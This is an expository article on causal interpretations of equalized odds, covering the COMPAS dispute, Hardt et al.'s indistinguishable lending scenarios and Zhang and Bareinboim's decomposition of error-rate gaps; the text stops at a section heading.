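# Causal interpretations of equalized odds: what unequal error rates reveal about how a prediction was produced

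## What equalized odds measures and the causal terms needed to interpret it

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay". A classifier satisfies it when, among people with the same true outcome, its error rates are the same for every protected group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, still describes it as foundational while criticizing how auditors use it. Checking it requires only the protected attribute A (such as race or sex), the true outcome Y (such as a new arrest) and the prediction Ŷ. The calculation uses no information about how the prediction was produced, and much of the later debate is about whether causal models can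 supply it.

A yes-or-no classifier has two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which examines a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

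| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, scored higher | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, scored higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (44.85%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.45%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (27.99%) | 461 of 966 (47.72%) |

Equalized odds requires each of the last two rows to show the same figure in both columns. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1. Equivalently, Ŷ is independent of A given Y, so if we already know a defendant's true outcome, learning the defendant's race does not help us guess the prediction. The same condition applied to a numerical score R, or to an outcome with more than two values, is called separation. If a score satisfies it, so does every yes-or-no classifier made by applying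 a single threshold to that score.

Two related criteria differ from equalized odds in what they condition on. Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group, regardless of true outcomes; in the table, the shares are 59% and 35%. Predictive parity requires the same share of flagged people in each group to go on to have the outcome; here the shares are 63% and 59%.

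### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a tool sold by the company Northpointe. It examined defendants who were scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labeled "low," and ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have scored above 4. Among those who did have a new arrest, white defendants were more likely to have scored low. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

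Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion, arguing that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, relied instead on calibration, which requires that a given score carry the same chance of a new arrest in every group. They reported that 29% of white and 35% of black defendants rated low risk were arrested again, compared with 73% and 75% of those rated high risk. They also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap in error rates persists at a stricter cutoff. Chouldechova also proved that an imperfect classifier with predictive parity must have unequal error rates wherever the groups' rates of reoffending differ.

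According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error in ProPublica's data inflated the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the shares used to assess predictive parity but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

So the figures on both sides can be true together, and the dispute was about what they meant, which was partly a question about causes. Flores and colleagues attributed the racial difference in rearrest to "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias", but a table of counts is not enough to determine whether that explanation is correct.

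### The original case for the criterion

Hardt and colleagues began with two problems with demographic parity. A bank could satisfy it by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in another, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. It might do this unintentionally if it had little data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups default at different rates. Equalized odds always allows one, because a classifier that makes no errors has no gap in error rates. More generally, equalized odds becomes easier to satisfy as predictions become more accurate.

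Their other argument was about who bears the consequences of bad predictions. Suppose a lender's model is accurate for the majority and poor for a minority. Without a constraint, the lender keeps most of the benefit, while creditworthy members of the minority are wrongly refused loans. Equalized odds requires the lender to equalize the error rates across the two groups. If it works from an existing score, it can set a different threshold for each group and sometimes add random noise, but the result can be no better than what the score achieves for the group it predicts worst. The lender now bears the cost of predicting poorly for the minority, so it has a reason to collect data that would improve those predictions.

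Both arguments assume that Y is recorded without bias. ProPublica's Y was a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant, so a perfect predictor of arrests would reproduce any bias in policing. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) objects that equalized odds allows a classifier to preserve bias in the recorded outcome.

Hardt and colleagues called their criterion "oblivious", meaning that it depends only on the joint distribution of A, Y and the prediction. They chose such a criterion because the workings of commercial scores are often secret, and because they thought that going further would require subjective judgments or causal assumptions about particular features. They made this choice even though they also proved that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain processes that differ in how fair they seem.

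### A causal model of a risk score

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, drew one for COMPAS. In simplified form its arrows are:

- A → W → Y
- Z → Y
- A ↔ Z
- A → Ŷ, W → Ŷ, Z → Ŷ

Here A is race and Y is reoffending. W is prior convictions, a mediator, meaning it lies on a causal path from A to Y. Z is background characteristics such as age and gender. The double-headed arrow marks an association between A and Z that comes from some unrecorded common cause. The last line lists the classifier's inputs.

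A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, such as W = f(A, U_W) for a person's convictions (W), where U_W stands for every unrecorded influence on them. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Intervening on race (A) changes race and its effects but leaves age (Z) as it was, whereas the Black and white defendants in the data may also differ in age.

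A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular person. Suppose heavier policing adds exactly one conviction to every black defendant's record, so that the number of convictions is W = U_W + A, with A = 1 for black defendants. The classifier flags anyone with three or more convictions. If a black defendant has three, we first infer that the background factor U_W is 2. We then set A to 0 and recompute W, which becomes 2, so the classifier no longer flags this defendant. The calculation is simple once the equation for W is known, but in practice someone has to assume that equation.

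The graph also shows three types of path between race and the prediction. A → Ŷ is the direct path. A → W → Ŷ is an indirect path because it runs through a mediator, W. A ↔ Z → Ŷ is spurious because race and the prediction are associated through Z, but neither affects the other along that path.

### Blocked paths and colliders

Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who share the same value of it. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) explains that conditioning on a mediator or a common cause blocks the path that runs through it. The paper's example is a program that targets ads for programming jobs using only visits to a programming website. If gender affects those visits only through whether someone is a programmer, then among programmers the visits carry no information about gender, and the program satisfies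 separation.

By contrast, a collider, which is a variable that two arrows on a path point into, blocks the path unless we condition on it or on one of its effects. When no open path remains between two variables, the graph d-separates them, and they must be statistically independent.

In the COMPAS graph, Y is a collider because W and Z both point into it, and equalized odds conditions on Y by definition. An invented example with two groups of 100 people shows the effect of this conditioning. Half of each group is young, so age is unrelated to group. In group 1, 60% of both young and old people have prior convictions, compared with 20% in group 0. Police rearrest everyone who is young or has prior convictions, and no one else. A classifier uses only age and flags everyone who is young.

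The classifier flags 50 people in each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. In group 1, 80 people have a new arrest, of whom 50 are young and 30 are older. The classifier misses the 30 older people, a false negative rate of 37.5%. In group 0, 60 people have a new arrest and it misses 10, a rate of 16.7%. It has no false positives in either group, but it fails equalized odds even though its only input, age, is independent of group membership. Age and group membership become associated when the comparison is limited to people with a new arrest, because anyone among them who is not young must have prior convictions, and people with prior convictions are more often in group 1. Baer and colleagues reach the same result for a loan's interest rate. In their example, the interest rate is independent of race, and both affect repayment.

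Data collection can condition on a collider before analysis begins. Loftus and colleagues describe police who stop people partly because of race and partly because of unrecorded signs associated with drug possession. Among the people stopped, race and drug possession will be associated even if they are not associated in the population.

D-separated variables are always independent, but variables connected by an open path can also be independent, because effects along different paths can cancel. Baer and colleagues give the example V2 = 3V1 + ε2, V3 = 2V1 + ε3 and V4 = −2V2 + 3V3 + ε4, where each ε is independent noise. V1 contributes −6V1 to V4 through V2 and +6V1 through V3, so V1 and V4 are independent. Faithfulness is the assumption that such cancellation never happens, so that every independence in the data reflects blocked paths. They note that exact cancellation is unusual unless someone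 has constructed the variables to produce it. The group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues can produce it, because they use A in the prediction to offset A's influence through other paths.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion that uses the causal model directly. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. Writing X for the person's other recorded features and U for the background factors, the condition is

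P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every alternative value a′. The subscript denotes the intervention on A. Both sides describe the same person, with the same history in the actual world, so the comparison is never between two different people who happen to look alike.

Their example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that group, even though it does not use race. In a linear version of the model, adding race to the regression removes the overcharge, because the driver's aggressiveness can be worked out from race and car color together. In general, the simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to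 predict only from variables that A does not affect. The classifier that flagged the young in the invented case does this, so it is counterfactually fair, but it fails equalized odds.

A group average is not enough to establish counterfactual fairness. Loftus and colleagues imagine a rule that predicts A for half the population and 1 − A for the other half. Changing everyone's A from 0 to 1 leaves the overall rate of positive predictions the same but flips every individual's prediction. Zhang and Bareinboim point out that counterfactual fairness concerns only the causal paths from A to the prediction, so it does not cover spurious links between race and the prediction. If A is a cause of Y, the perfect predictor Ŷ = Y satisfies equalized odds, the criterion of Hardt and colleagues, but fails counterfactual fairness.

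The word "counterfactual" has two uses in this literature. Counterfactual fairness concerns a hypothetical change to a person's group, for example, whether a defendant would have received the same score if white. Counterfactual equalized odds, which *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) traces to Coston and colleagues (2020), keeps the person's group fixed and changes the decision. Detaining a defendant prevents the arrest that the score was meant to predict, so this criterion measures errors against what the defendant would have done if released. A classifier can satisfy either criterion without satisfying the other.

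## Why error rates alone cannot show what produced them

In the COMPAS graph, direct, indirect and spurious paths link race to the prediction, but an error-rate gap is a single number. Zhang and Bareinboim use an extreme version of that graph to show that the number can be the same whichever path is responsible. In their example, race (A), prior convictions (W) and background characteristics (Z) always share the same value, either 0 or 1. A classifier that copies A therefore makes the same predictions, and has the same error-rate gap, as one that copies W or one that copies Z.

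All three classifiers flag everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, so each has a false positive rate of 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0, an error-rate gap of 1. The classifier that copies A uses the defendant's race. The one that copies W uses convictions, which race affects in this model, and the one that copies Z uses a background characteristic that race does not affect. The difference would appear only if somebody intervened. If a court erased the convictions of a defendant in group 1, the classifier that copies W would stop flagging that defendant and the other two would not, but the recorded data contain no such defendant.

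Zhang and Bareinboim cite a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, for the rule that a plaintiff must show a strong causal connection between the challenged practice and the statistical disparity. On their reading, unequal error rates alone would not establish liability.

Real data sets do not have three identical columns, but Hardt and colleagues had already constructed a more realistic pair of cases, in which people within each group vary and the score is as accurate as the available information allows.

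### Two scenarios with identical statistics

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay. A and Y each take the values 1 and −1, and Y = 1 means the applicant repays. R* is the most accurate score the lender could build, and R̃ is the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds.

In Scenario I, the lender sees X2, a summary of the applicant's financial activity that is related to group membership only through repayment. Among people who repay, X2 has the same distribution in both groups, and the same is true among people who default, so X2 satisfies equalized odds on its own. But one group repays more often than the other, so the lender can predict repayment better by adding group membership to the score, or a stand-in for it such as the language an applicant speaks at home. Hardt and colleagues remark that the resulting score seems to be "profiling".

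In Scenario II, the lender sees X3, the applicant's wealth. The groups differ in wealth, and the chance of repayment depends only on wealth. The most accurate score is wealth itself, and knowing an applicant's group would not improve it. But this score fails equalized odds, because even among people who repay, members of the richer group are richer on average. To satisfy the criterion, the lender must subtract group membership from wealth, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". Critics of equalized odds later used graphs of this kind to argue that the criterion itself is flawed.

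| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| Group | A = 1 or −1, equally likely | A = 1 or −1, equally likely |
| Feature | X2 = Y + noise | X3 follows N(A + 1, 1) with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2A)), otherwise N(A − 1, 1) |
| Repayment | Y = A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), about 0.88 | Y = 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2·X3)) |
| Most accurate score R* | A + X2 | X3 |
| Best equalized-odds score R̃ | X2 | X3 − A |

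N(m, 1) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, and the noise in Scenario I follows N(0, 1). The two scenarios have different equations but give the same joint distribution of Y, A, R* and R̃.

In Scenario I, R* = A + Y + noise. In group 1, scores center on 2 for the 88% of people with Y = 1 and on 0 for the other 12%. In group −1, scores center on −2 for 88% of people and on 0 for the other 12%. The formula for wealth in Scenario II produces the same mixture in each group.

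A person with a given score R* has the same chance of repaying in both scenarios. In Scenario I, the odds of repayment for someone in group a are e^(2a) to 1 before the lender looks at X2. Observing X2 = x multiplies those odds by e^(2x), the ratio of the heights at x of two normal curves centered on 1 and −1. The odds become e^(2(a + x)), or e^(2R*), so once we know R*, knowing the person's group doesn't change them. In Scenario II, the repayment equation sets the odds at e^(2·X3), which is also e^(2R*). Each group is the same size in both scenarios, and R̃ equals R* − A in both, so all four variables have the same joint distribution.

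Suppose the lender approves anyone whose score is above zero. The equations then give these error rates in either scenario:

| | Group 1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, refused using R* | 2.3% | 50% |
| Would default, approved using R* | 50% | 2.3% |
| Would repay, refused using R̃ | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Would default, approved using R̃ | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Equalizing the error rates roughly doubles the lender's mistakes, from 8% of all applicants to 16%. In both scenarios, an auditor would find the same gap in error rates and the same increase in mistakes from closing it.

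We might judge the same decision differently depending on the scenario. Two applicants both have R* = 0.5, which gives each a 73% chance of repaying, but the first belongs to group 1 and the second to group −1. Their values of R̃ are −0.5 and 1.5 respectively, so a lender who uses R̃ refuses the first and approves the second. In Scenario II, the two applicants have the same wealth, and the lender treated them differently because of their group. In Scenario I, the second applicant has the better financial record, and the lender approved that person by ignoring group membership.

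Other tests that use only A, Y and the score have the same limitation. R* is calibrated in both scenarios, since people with the same score are equally likely to repay in each group, while R̃ is calibrated in neither. An auditor who checked calibration, the test COMPAS's defenders preferred, as well as the error rates ProPublica compared, would therefore still be unable to determine which scenario applies.

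### Why the features do not settle it

Suppose the auditor obtains the lender's full data file, with columns A, Y, X2 and X3. In every row, X3 = A + X2. In Scenario I, X2 is a real financial record, and someone calculated X3 by adding A to it. In Scenario II, X3 is the real measurement, and someone calculated X2 by subtracting A from it. Any correlation or regression the auditor computes will be the same in both scenarios, so the auditor cannot tell from the file which one occurred.

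To tell the scenarios apart, the auditor needs to know what the columns mean or run an experiment. If X3 is each applicant's bank balance on the day of the application, it existed before the loan and could have affected repayment. In an experiment, giving an applicant enough money to raise X3 by 1 would multiply the odds of repayment by about 7.4 in Scenario II, but changing X3 would have no effect on repayment in Scenario I, where it is only a sum. Both methods use information from outside the joint distribution. Hardt and colleagues therefore conclude that the features offer no further insight unless someone attaches meaning to them or makes causal assumptions about them.

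### Resolving variables and unresolved discrimination

The two scenarios seem to differ in fairness, but Hardt and colleagues had no formal definition of the difference. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017), which Hardt co-wrote, supplied one, starting from a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973, the graduate division admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but men's and women's admission rates did not differ significantly within individual departments (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). Women had applied more often to departments that turned most applicants away.

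This explanation clears the university of discrimination only if we accept department choice as a legitimate reason for the difference. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable resolving if A influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forward) leads from A to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, the path from sex through department to admission is acceptable, and only a direct arrow from sex to admission would count as unresolved discrimination.

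Calling a variable resolving is a moral judgment and can change with the decision. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) gives the example of physical strength, which might be resolving in hiring for a physical job but not for other work. People may also disagree about the same variable in the same decision. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal Humility* that a variable such as education might be a legitimate mediator in one causal account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another.

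Agreeing on which variables are resolving does not solve the problem of the two scenarios. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. The same is true of the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds. Their theorem covers criteria that use the features as well as those that use only A, Y and the prediction.

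The proof uses the scenarios from Hardt and colleagues. Suppose we accept wealth, X3, as resolving. In Scenario II, the only path from A to R* runs through wealth, so R* does not exhibit unresolved discrimination. In Scenario I, the lender adds A directly to the score, so R* does exhibit it. Any test that depends only on the joint distribution must give the same answer in both scenarios, and that answer will be wrong in one of them.

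A similar comparison works for R̃ if we treat repayment as a resolving variable. R̃ satisfies equalized odds in both scenarios, but in Scenario I group membership affects R̃ only through repayment. In Scenario II, the lender subtracts A directly, which creates a path from A to R̃ that does not go through repayment.

When the true outcome Y is the only resolving variable, the condition allows A to affect the prediction only through Y. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as a causal analog of equalized odds. A predictor can satisfy either condition while violating the other. R̃ in Scenario II satisfies equalized odds but violates the causal version. The invented classifier that flagged the young satisfies the causal version, because no directed path leads from group membership to age, but it violates equalized odds because its false negative rates differ between the groups.

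### How far the theorem reaches

A single pair of cases is enough to prove the theorem that observational criteria fail in general. The theorem would matter less if such pairs were rare, and there is some reason to suspect that they are. In Scenario I, the graph guarantees that X2 is independent of A given Y. In Scenario II, it guarantees that Y is independent of A given X3. Both independences hold in both scenarios, so each scenario has one that its graph does not guarantee, which violates faithfulness. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that observational data can reveal unresolved discrimination under established conditions, including faithfulness.

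They answer that faithfulness fails naturally when people design predictors. This is plausible because both independences in the example come from ordinary design goals. The most accurate possible score already contains everything A can contribute to predicting Y, so Y is independent of A given that score, whatever the graph looks like. A designer who enforces equalized odds creates the other independence on purpose.

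The answer is weaker when the auditor knows which columns are original measurements. An auditor who knows that X3 is a measurement and X2 is a calculation can leave out X2 and examine only A, X3 and Y. If faithfulness holds among these three, the independence of Y and A given X3 points to Scenario II. But an auditor who knows which columns are measurements already knows something about how the data arose.

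Bhadane and colleagues show that an observational test can detect direct discrimination under certain causal assumptions. Suppose that sex may affect department choice, that both may affect admission, and that no unrecorded factor affects more than one of them. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then men and women who apply to the same department must have the same chance of admission. A large enough difference within departments would refute the hypothesis of no direct effect.

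The conclusion depends on the assumption about unrecorded factors. The statistician William Kruskal challenged that assumption in an exchange with Peter Bickel, an author of the original Berkeley study. If some unrecorded factor, such as state of residence, affects both department choice and admission, then department choice is a collider. Comparing men and women within a department would then create an association between sex and that factor, which could hide discrimination or create the appearance of it.

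Bhadane and colleagues derive a test that allows for such a factor. For each department, the test compares the proportion of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted with the same proportion for women, and takes the larger. It does the same for applicants who were rejected. If sex affects admission only through department choice, the two larger proportions cannot add up to more than 1.

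This requirement is easy to meet at a university with 101 departments. Each department drew far less than half of the applicants of either sex, so the sum stays below 1 no matter whom the committees admitted. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that any data satisfying the inequalities could have come from a process in which sex had no direct effect. Once we allow for one kind of unrecorded factor, the Berkeley figures can therefore no longer refute the claim that the committees were fair, but they don't show that the claim is true.

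A correct graph is also not enough to answer every causal question. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) constructs two models that share a graph and generate the same observational data but differ substantially in counterfactual fairness. Once we have chosen the resolving variables, we can check for unresolved discrimination using only the paths in the graph. Counterfactual fairness also depends on how each individual would respond to a change in A, so assessing it requires stronger assumptions about the model's equations.

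### What a gap still measures

The error-rate gap is still real. In both scenarios, a lender who uses R* refuses half of the people in group −1 who would have repaid, compared with 2.3% of those in group 1. Those applicants lose the loan whether the lender profiled them or looked only at their wealth.

Hardt and colleagues defend correcting the gap even in Scenario II, where they compare the correction to affirmative action. They argue that an uncertain score can be more closely tied to group membership than the outcome is. In this example, A has a correlation of 0.76 with repayment and 0.83 with R*. Subtracting A from the score compensates for the excess and moves the burden of uncertainty from applicants to the lender. Someone who thinks that people with equal wealth deserve equal treatment could accept both figures and still reject the correction. They would disagree with Hardt and colleagues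 about who should bear the burden of an imperfect prediction, and the error rates cannot resolve that disagreement.

If conditioning on the true outcome Y blocked every path between race and the prediction, error rates would be equal across racial groups. A gap in the population therefore means that at least one path remains open, but we cannot tell from the gap alone which one. The gap could come from a direct use of race, a mediator such as wealth, or an association created by conditioning on Y. Equal error rates do not prove that every path is blocked, because effects along open paths may cancel out.

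Hardt and colleagues therefore describe their criterion as a way to find and measure possible problems. They do not treat equal error rates as proof of fairness, or unequal ones as proof of unfairness, and they think settling either question requires substantial investigation of the domain. Zanna and colleagues take a similar view of statistical criteria in general. A disparity might reflect discrimination, prior disadvantage, measurement error or legitimate differences in qualification, and measuring it does not establish which.

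What to do about the gap also depends on its cause. In Scenario I, the lender can close it by removing group membership from the score. In Scenario II, the score never included group membership, so the lender would have to find better predictors of repayment, adjust scores by group, or leave the gap in place while someone else addresses the difference in wealth. To choose among such remedies, an analyst needs to know how much of the gap comes from each path, which Zhang and Bareinboim set out to calculate.

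## Splitting the error-rate gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

To calculate how much of the gap comes from each type of path, Zhang and Bareinboim imagine changing what the classifier receives along that type of path while the others stay the same. They count the resulting change in the error rate as that type's part of the gap. Their thought experiments concern defendants who do not reoffend, so the errors are false positives.

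### Three thought experiments

Suppose a classifier receives "Black" as the race of a white defendant who does not reoffend, while the defendant's convictions, age and everything else stay as recorded. If the prediction changes, the classifier is responding to race itself. The counterfactual direct error rate is the average change over all white defendants who do not reoffend.

For the indirect path, the classifier receives the same defendant's true race and background characteristics, but with the number of prior convictions the defendant would have had if they had been Black and still not reoffended. If heavier policing adds a conviction to Black defendants' records, that number rises by one. The average change in the prediction is the counterfactual indirect error rate.

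To measure the spurious part, we compare what the classifier would predict for two defendants who do not reoffend, one white and one Black, if both were white. Race then has the same causal influence on both predictions, so any remaining difference must come from characteristics that race does not affect, such as age. The average difference is the counterfactual spurious error rate.

To write these down, let 0 stand for white and 1 for Black. P(ŷ_{1, W_0} | a, y) is the probability of the prediction ŷ, among people in group a with outcome y, if the classifier received A = 1 together with the convictions each person would have had under A = 0. A single subscript, as in ŷ_0, sets A to that value everywhere. For the COMPAS graph, the definitions are:

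- Direct: ER^d_{0,1}(ŷ | a, y) = P(ŷ_{1, W_0} | a, y) − P(ŷ_0 | a, y)
- Indirect: ER^i_{0,1}(ŷ | a, y) = P(ŷ_{0, W_1} | a, y) − P(ŷ_0 | a, y)
- Spurious: ER^s_{0,1}(ŷ | y) = P(ŷ_0 | A = 1, y) − P(ŷ_0 | A = 0, y)

In some problems the outcome affects a feature, as a disease affects a test result. The general definitions therefore also hold Y at its actual value while recomputing the features.

These measures distinguish cases that error rates cannot. The gap of 1 is entirely direct for the classifier that copies race, entirely indirect for the one that copies convictions, and entirely spurious for the one that copies a background characteristic. For the lender's most accurate score, the gap is entirely direct in Scenario I, where the lender adds group membership to a financial record, and not at all direct in Scenario II, where the score is the applicant's wealth.

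Zhang and Bareinboim prove that a part must be zero if no open path of its type connects A to the prediction among people with the same outcome. A nonzero part is therefore evidence that such a path exists. A part of zero is weaker evidence that no path exists, because each part is an average. For example, the earlier rule predicts A for half the population and 1 − A for the other half. If the split is random, the direct part is zero even though a change of race would flip every prediction.

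### The causal explanation formula

Zhang and Bareinboim's central result, which they call the causal explanation formula, connects the three measures to the gap:

P(ŷ | A = 1, y) − P(ŷ | A = 0, y) = ER^d_{0,1}(ŷ | A = 0, y) − ER^i_{1,0}(ŷ | A = 0, y) − ER^s_{1,0}(ŷ | y)

The error-rate gap equals the direct error rate for a change from group 0 to group 1, minus the indirect and spurious error rates for the opposite change.

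An invented example shows where the reversed terms come from. A hospital uses a classifier to detect a disease, and we look only at healthy people, so every flag is a false positive. W = 1 means an abnormal blood test and Z = 1 means an age over 60. Group membership affects the blood test. It does not affect age, but the groups happen to differ in age. The classifier flags a healthy person with probability

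0.1 + 0.1A + 0.4W + 0.2Z

Among healthy people, 20% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have an abnormal test, regardless of age. In group 0, 30% of healthy people are over 60, compared with 50% in group 1. We start with group 0 and make one change at a time until we reach group 1.

| Healthy people considered | Group entered in the classifier | Abnormal test | Over 60 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
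| Group 0 as they are | 0 | 20% | 30% | 0.24 |
| Group 0 with a different group entered | 1 | 20% | 30% | 0.34 |
| Group 0 with different test results as well | 1 | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Group 1 as they are | 1 | 60% | 50% | 0.54 |

The gap of 0.30 consists of 0.10 from the direct path, 0.16 from the indirect path and 0.04 from the spurious path. If the hospital stopped entering group membership, a gap of 0.20 would remain, most of it due to the blood test.

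The formula uses the same four rates. The direct term is 0.34 − 0.24. The reversed indirect term begins with the changed test results and puts the original ones back, so it is 0.34 − 0.50. The reversed spurious term compares group 0 with group 1 when everyone has A = 1, so it is 0.50 − 0.54. Substituting these gives

(0.34 − 0.24) − (0.34 − 0.50) − (0.50 − 0.54) = 0.54 − 0.24

The two intermediate rates, 0.34 and 0.50, each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Zhang and Bareinboim prove the general formula the same way, by adding and subtracting intermediate probabilities. Their proof does not depend on the form of the equations, so the formula holds for any classifier and any structural causal model.

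### When the order of the changes matters

In this example each input adds a fixed amount to the chance of a flag, so the order of the changes does not affect the size of the parts. If the classifier instead gives an abnormal test more weight in group 1, which adds a term of 0.1AW, the false positive rate in group 1 rises to 0.60 and the gap to 0.36. The size of the direct part then depends on whether we change the group input before or after the blood test.

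| | Group input changed first | Blood test changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Direct part | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Indirect part | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Spurious part | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The extra weight affects only the 40% of people whose test result changes, and only once the classifier also receives A = 1. It contributes 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is counted in whichever of the direct and indirect changes comes second. Zhang and Bareinboim prove four versions of the formula in the technical report version of their paper, with the direct change before or after the indirect one and the spurious change at the beginning or the end. All four are correct, and nothing in the data favors one of them. If the hospital had limited the direct part to 0.15, its classifier would pass under one order and fail under the other.

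### What the spurious part includes

The spurious part includes associations due to a shared cause, such as whatever made one group older than the other in the hospital example, and any association that appears because we condition on the outcome. The earlier classifier that flags all young people uses neither group membership nor anything that group membership affects, so its direct and indirect parts are zero. Its entire gap in false negative rates, 20.8 percentage points, is spurious and exists only because the comparison is limited to people with a new arrest.

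Zhang and Bareinboim show such associations by redrawing the causal graph without the outcome Y and adding a double-headed arrow between any variables that become associated once Y is known. A reviewer of an early draft objected that learning someone's outcome can change what we infer about that person but not a causal process. Zhang and Bareinboim replied that the redrawn graph only shows the open paths and does not change the mechanisms.

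The remedy depends on the kind of association. A policymaker might be able to address a shared cause, such as residential segregation, but an association that comes from conditioning on Y may not correspond to any process that anyone could change. The formula combines both kinds into one number.

### Estimating the parts from data

If we know every equation in the causal model, we can calculate each part exactly, but usually we have only a graph and a data set. Zhang and Bareinboim give a condition, the explanation criterion, under which we can calculate the parts from ordinary conditional probabilities.

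The condition begins by dividing the classifier's inputs into those that neither A nor Y affects, such as age, and all the others, such as a blood test. It then requires a set C of recorded variables that meets three requirements:

- C includes every input that neither A nor Y affects.
- C leaves out any variable that lies on a causal path from A or Y to the remaining inputs, and anything that such a variable affects.
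- C blocks every spurious path between A or Y and those remaining inputs.

If such a set exists, then among people with the same values of C, the test results we observe in group 1 are the ones that members of group 0 would have had as members of group 1. In the hospital example, the disease affects the blood test and the test does not affect the disease, so age alone can serve as C. Writing f(a, w, z) for the probability that the classifier flags someone with those inputs, the parts are:

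- Direct: Σ [f(1, w, z) − f(0, w, z)] P(w | A = 0, c, y) P(c | A = 0, y)
- Indirect: Σ f(1, w, z) [P(w | A = 1, c, y) − P(w | A = 0, c, y)] P(c | A = 0, y)
- Spurious: Σ f(1, w, z) P(w | A = 1, c, y) [P(c | A = 1, y) − P(c | A = 0, y)]

Each sum runs over all values of w and c. These expressions already include the minus signs of the causal explanation formula, so they add up to the gap. The sums become impractical with many features, so Zhang and Bareinboim offer a version that weights each record by the estimated probability of belonging to each group, given C and the outcome. Its accuracy depends on modeling that probability correctly.

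In the COMPAS graph, convictions affect reoffending, so the arrow W → Y is a spurious path between Y and W. It has no intermediate variable to condition on, so no set C can block it. We need to know how many convictions white defendants who did not reoffend would have had if they were Black, but we cannot learn this from Black defendants who did not reoffend. Those Black defendants avoided reoffending with the convictions they actually had, while some of the white defendants might have reoffended if they had a longer record.

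The explanation criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and the direct part in the formula can be calculated even when the criterion is not met. Anyone who can run the classifier can enter each white defendant who did not reoffend twice, once as white and once as Black, leaving convictions and other characteristics as recorded, and compare the results. The COMPAS graph still prevents us from separating the indirect part from the spurious part.

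When a part cannot be calculated exactly, an analyst may still be able to find a range for it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, which Zhang and Bareinboim wrote with Saeyoung Rho, does this by sampling many causal models that fit both the graph and the data. It finds a 25-percentage-point difference between Black defendants and everyone else in how often they receive a COMPAS score above 5, whatever their later outcome. It attributes all of this difference to spurious paths, with a 95% interval of 23 to 28 points. But the direct and indirect parts are zero only because its graph, which an algorithm partly inferred from the data, has no causal path from race to the score, whereas the 2018 graph has two. For age, the interval for the spurious part runs from −26 to 32 points, so even its direction is uncertain.

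### Training a classifier with limits on each part

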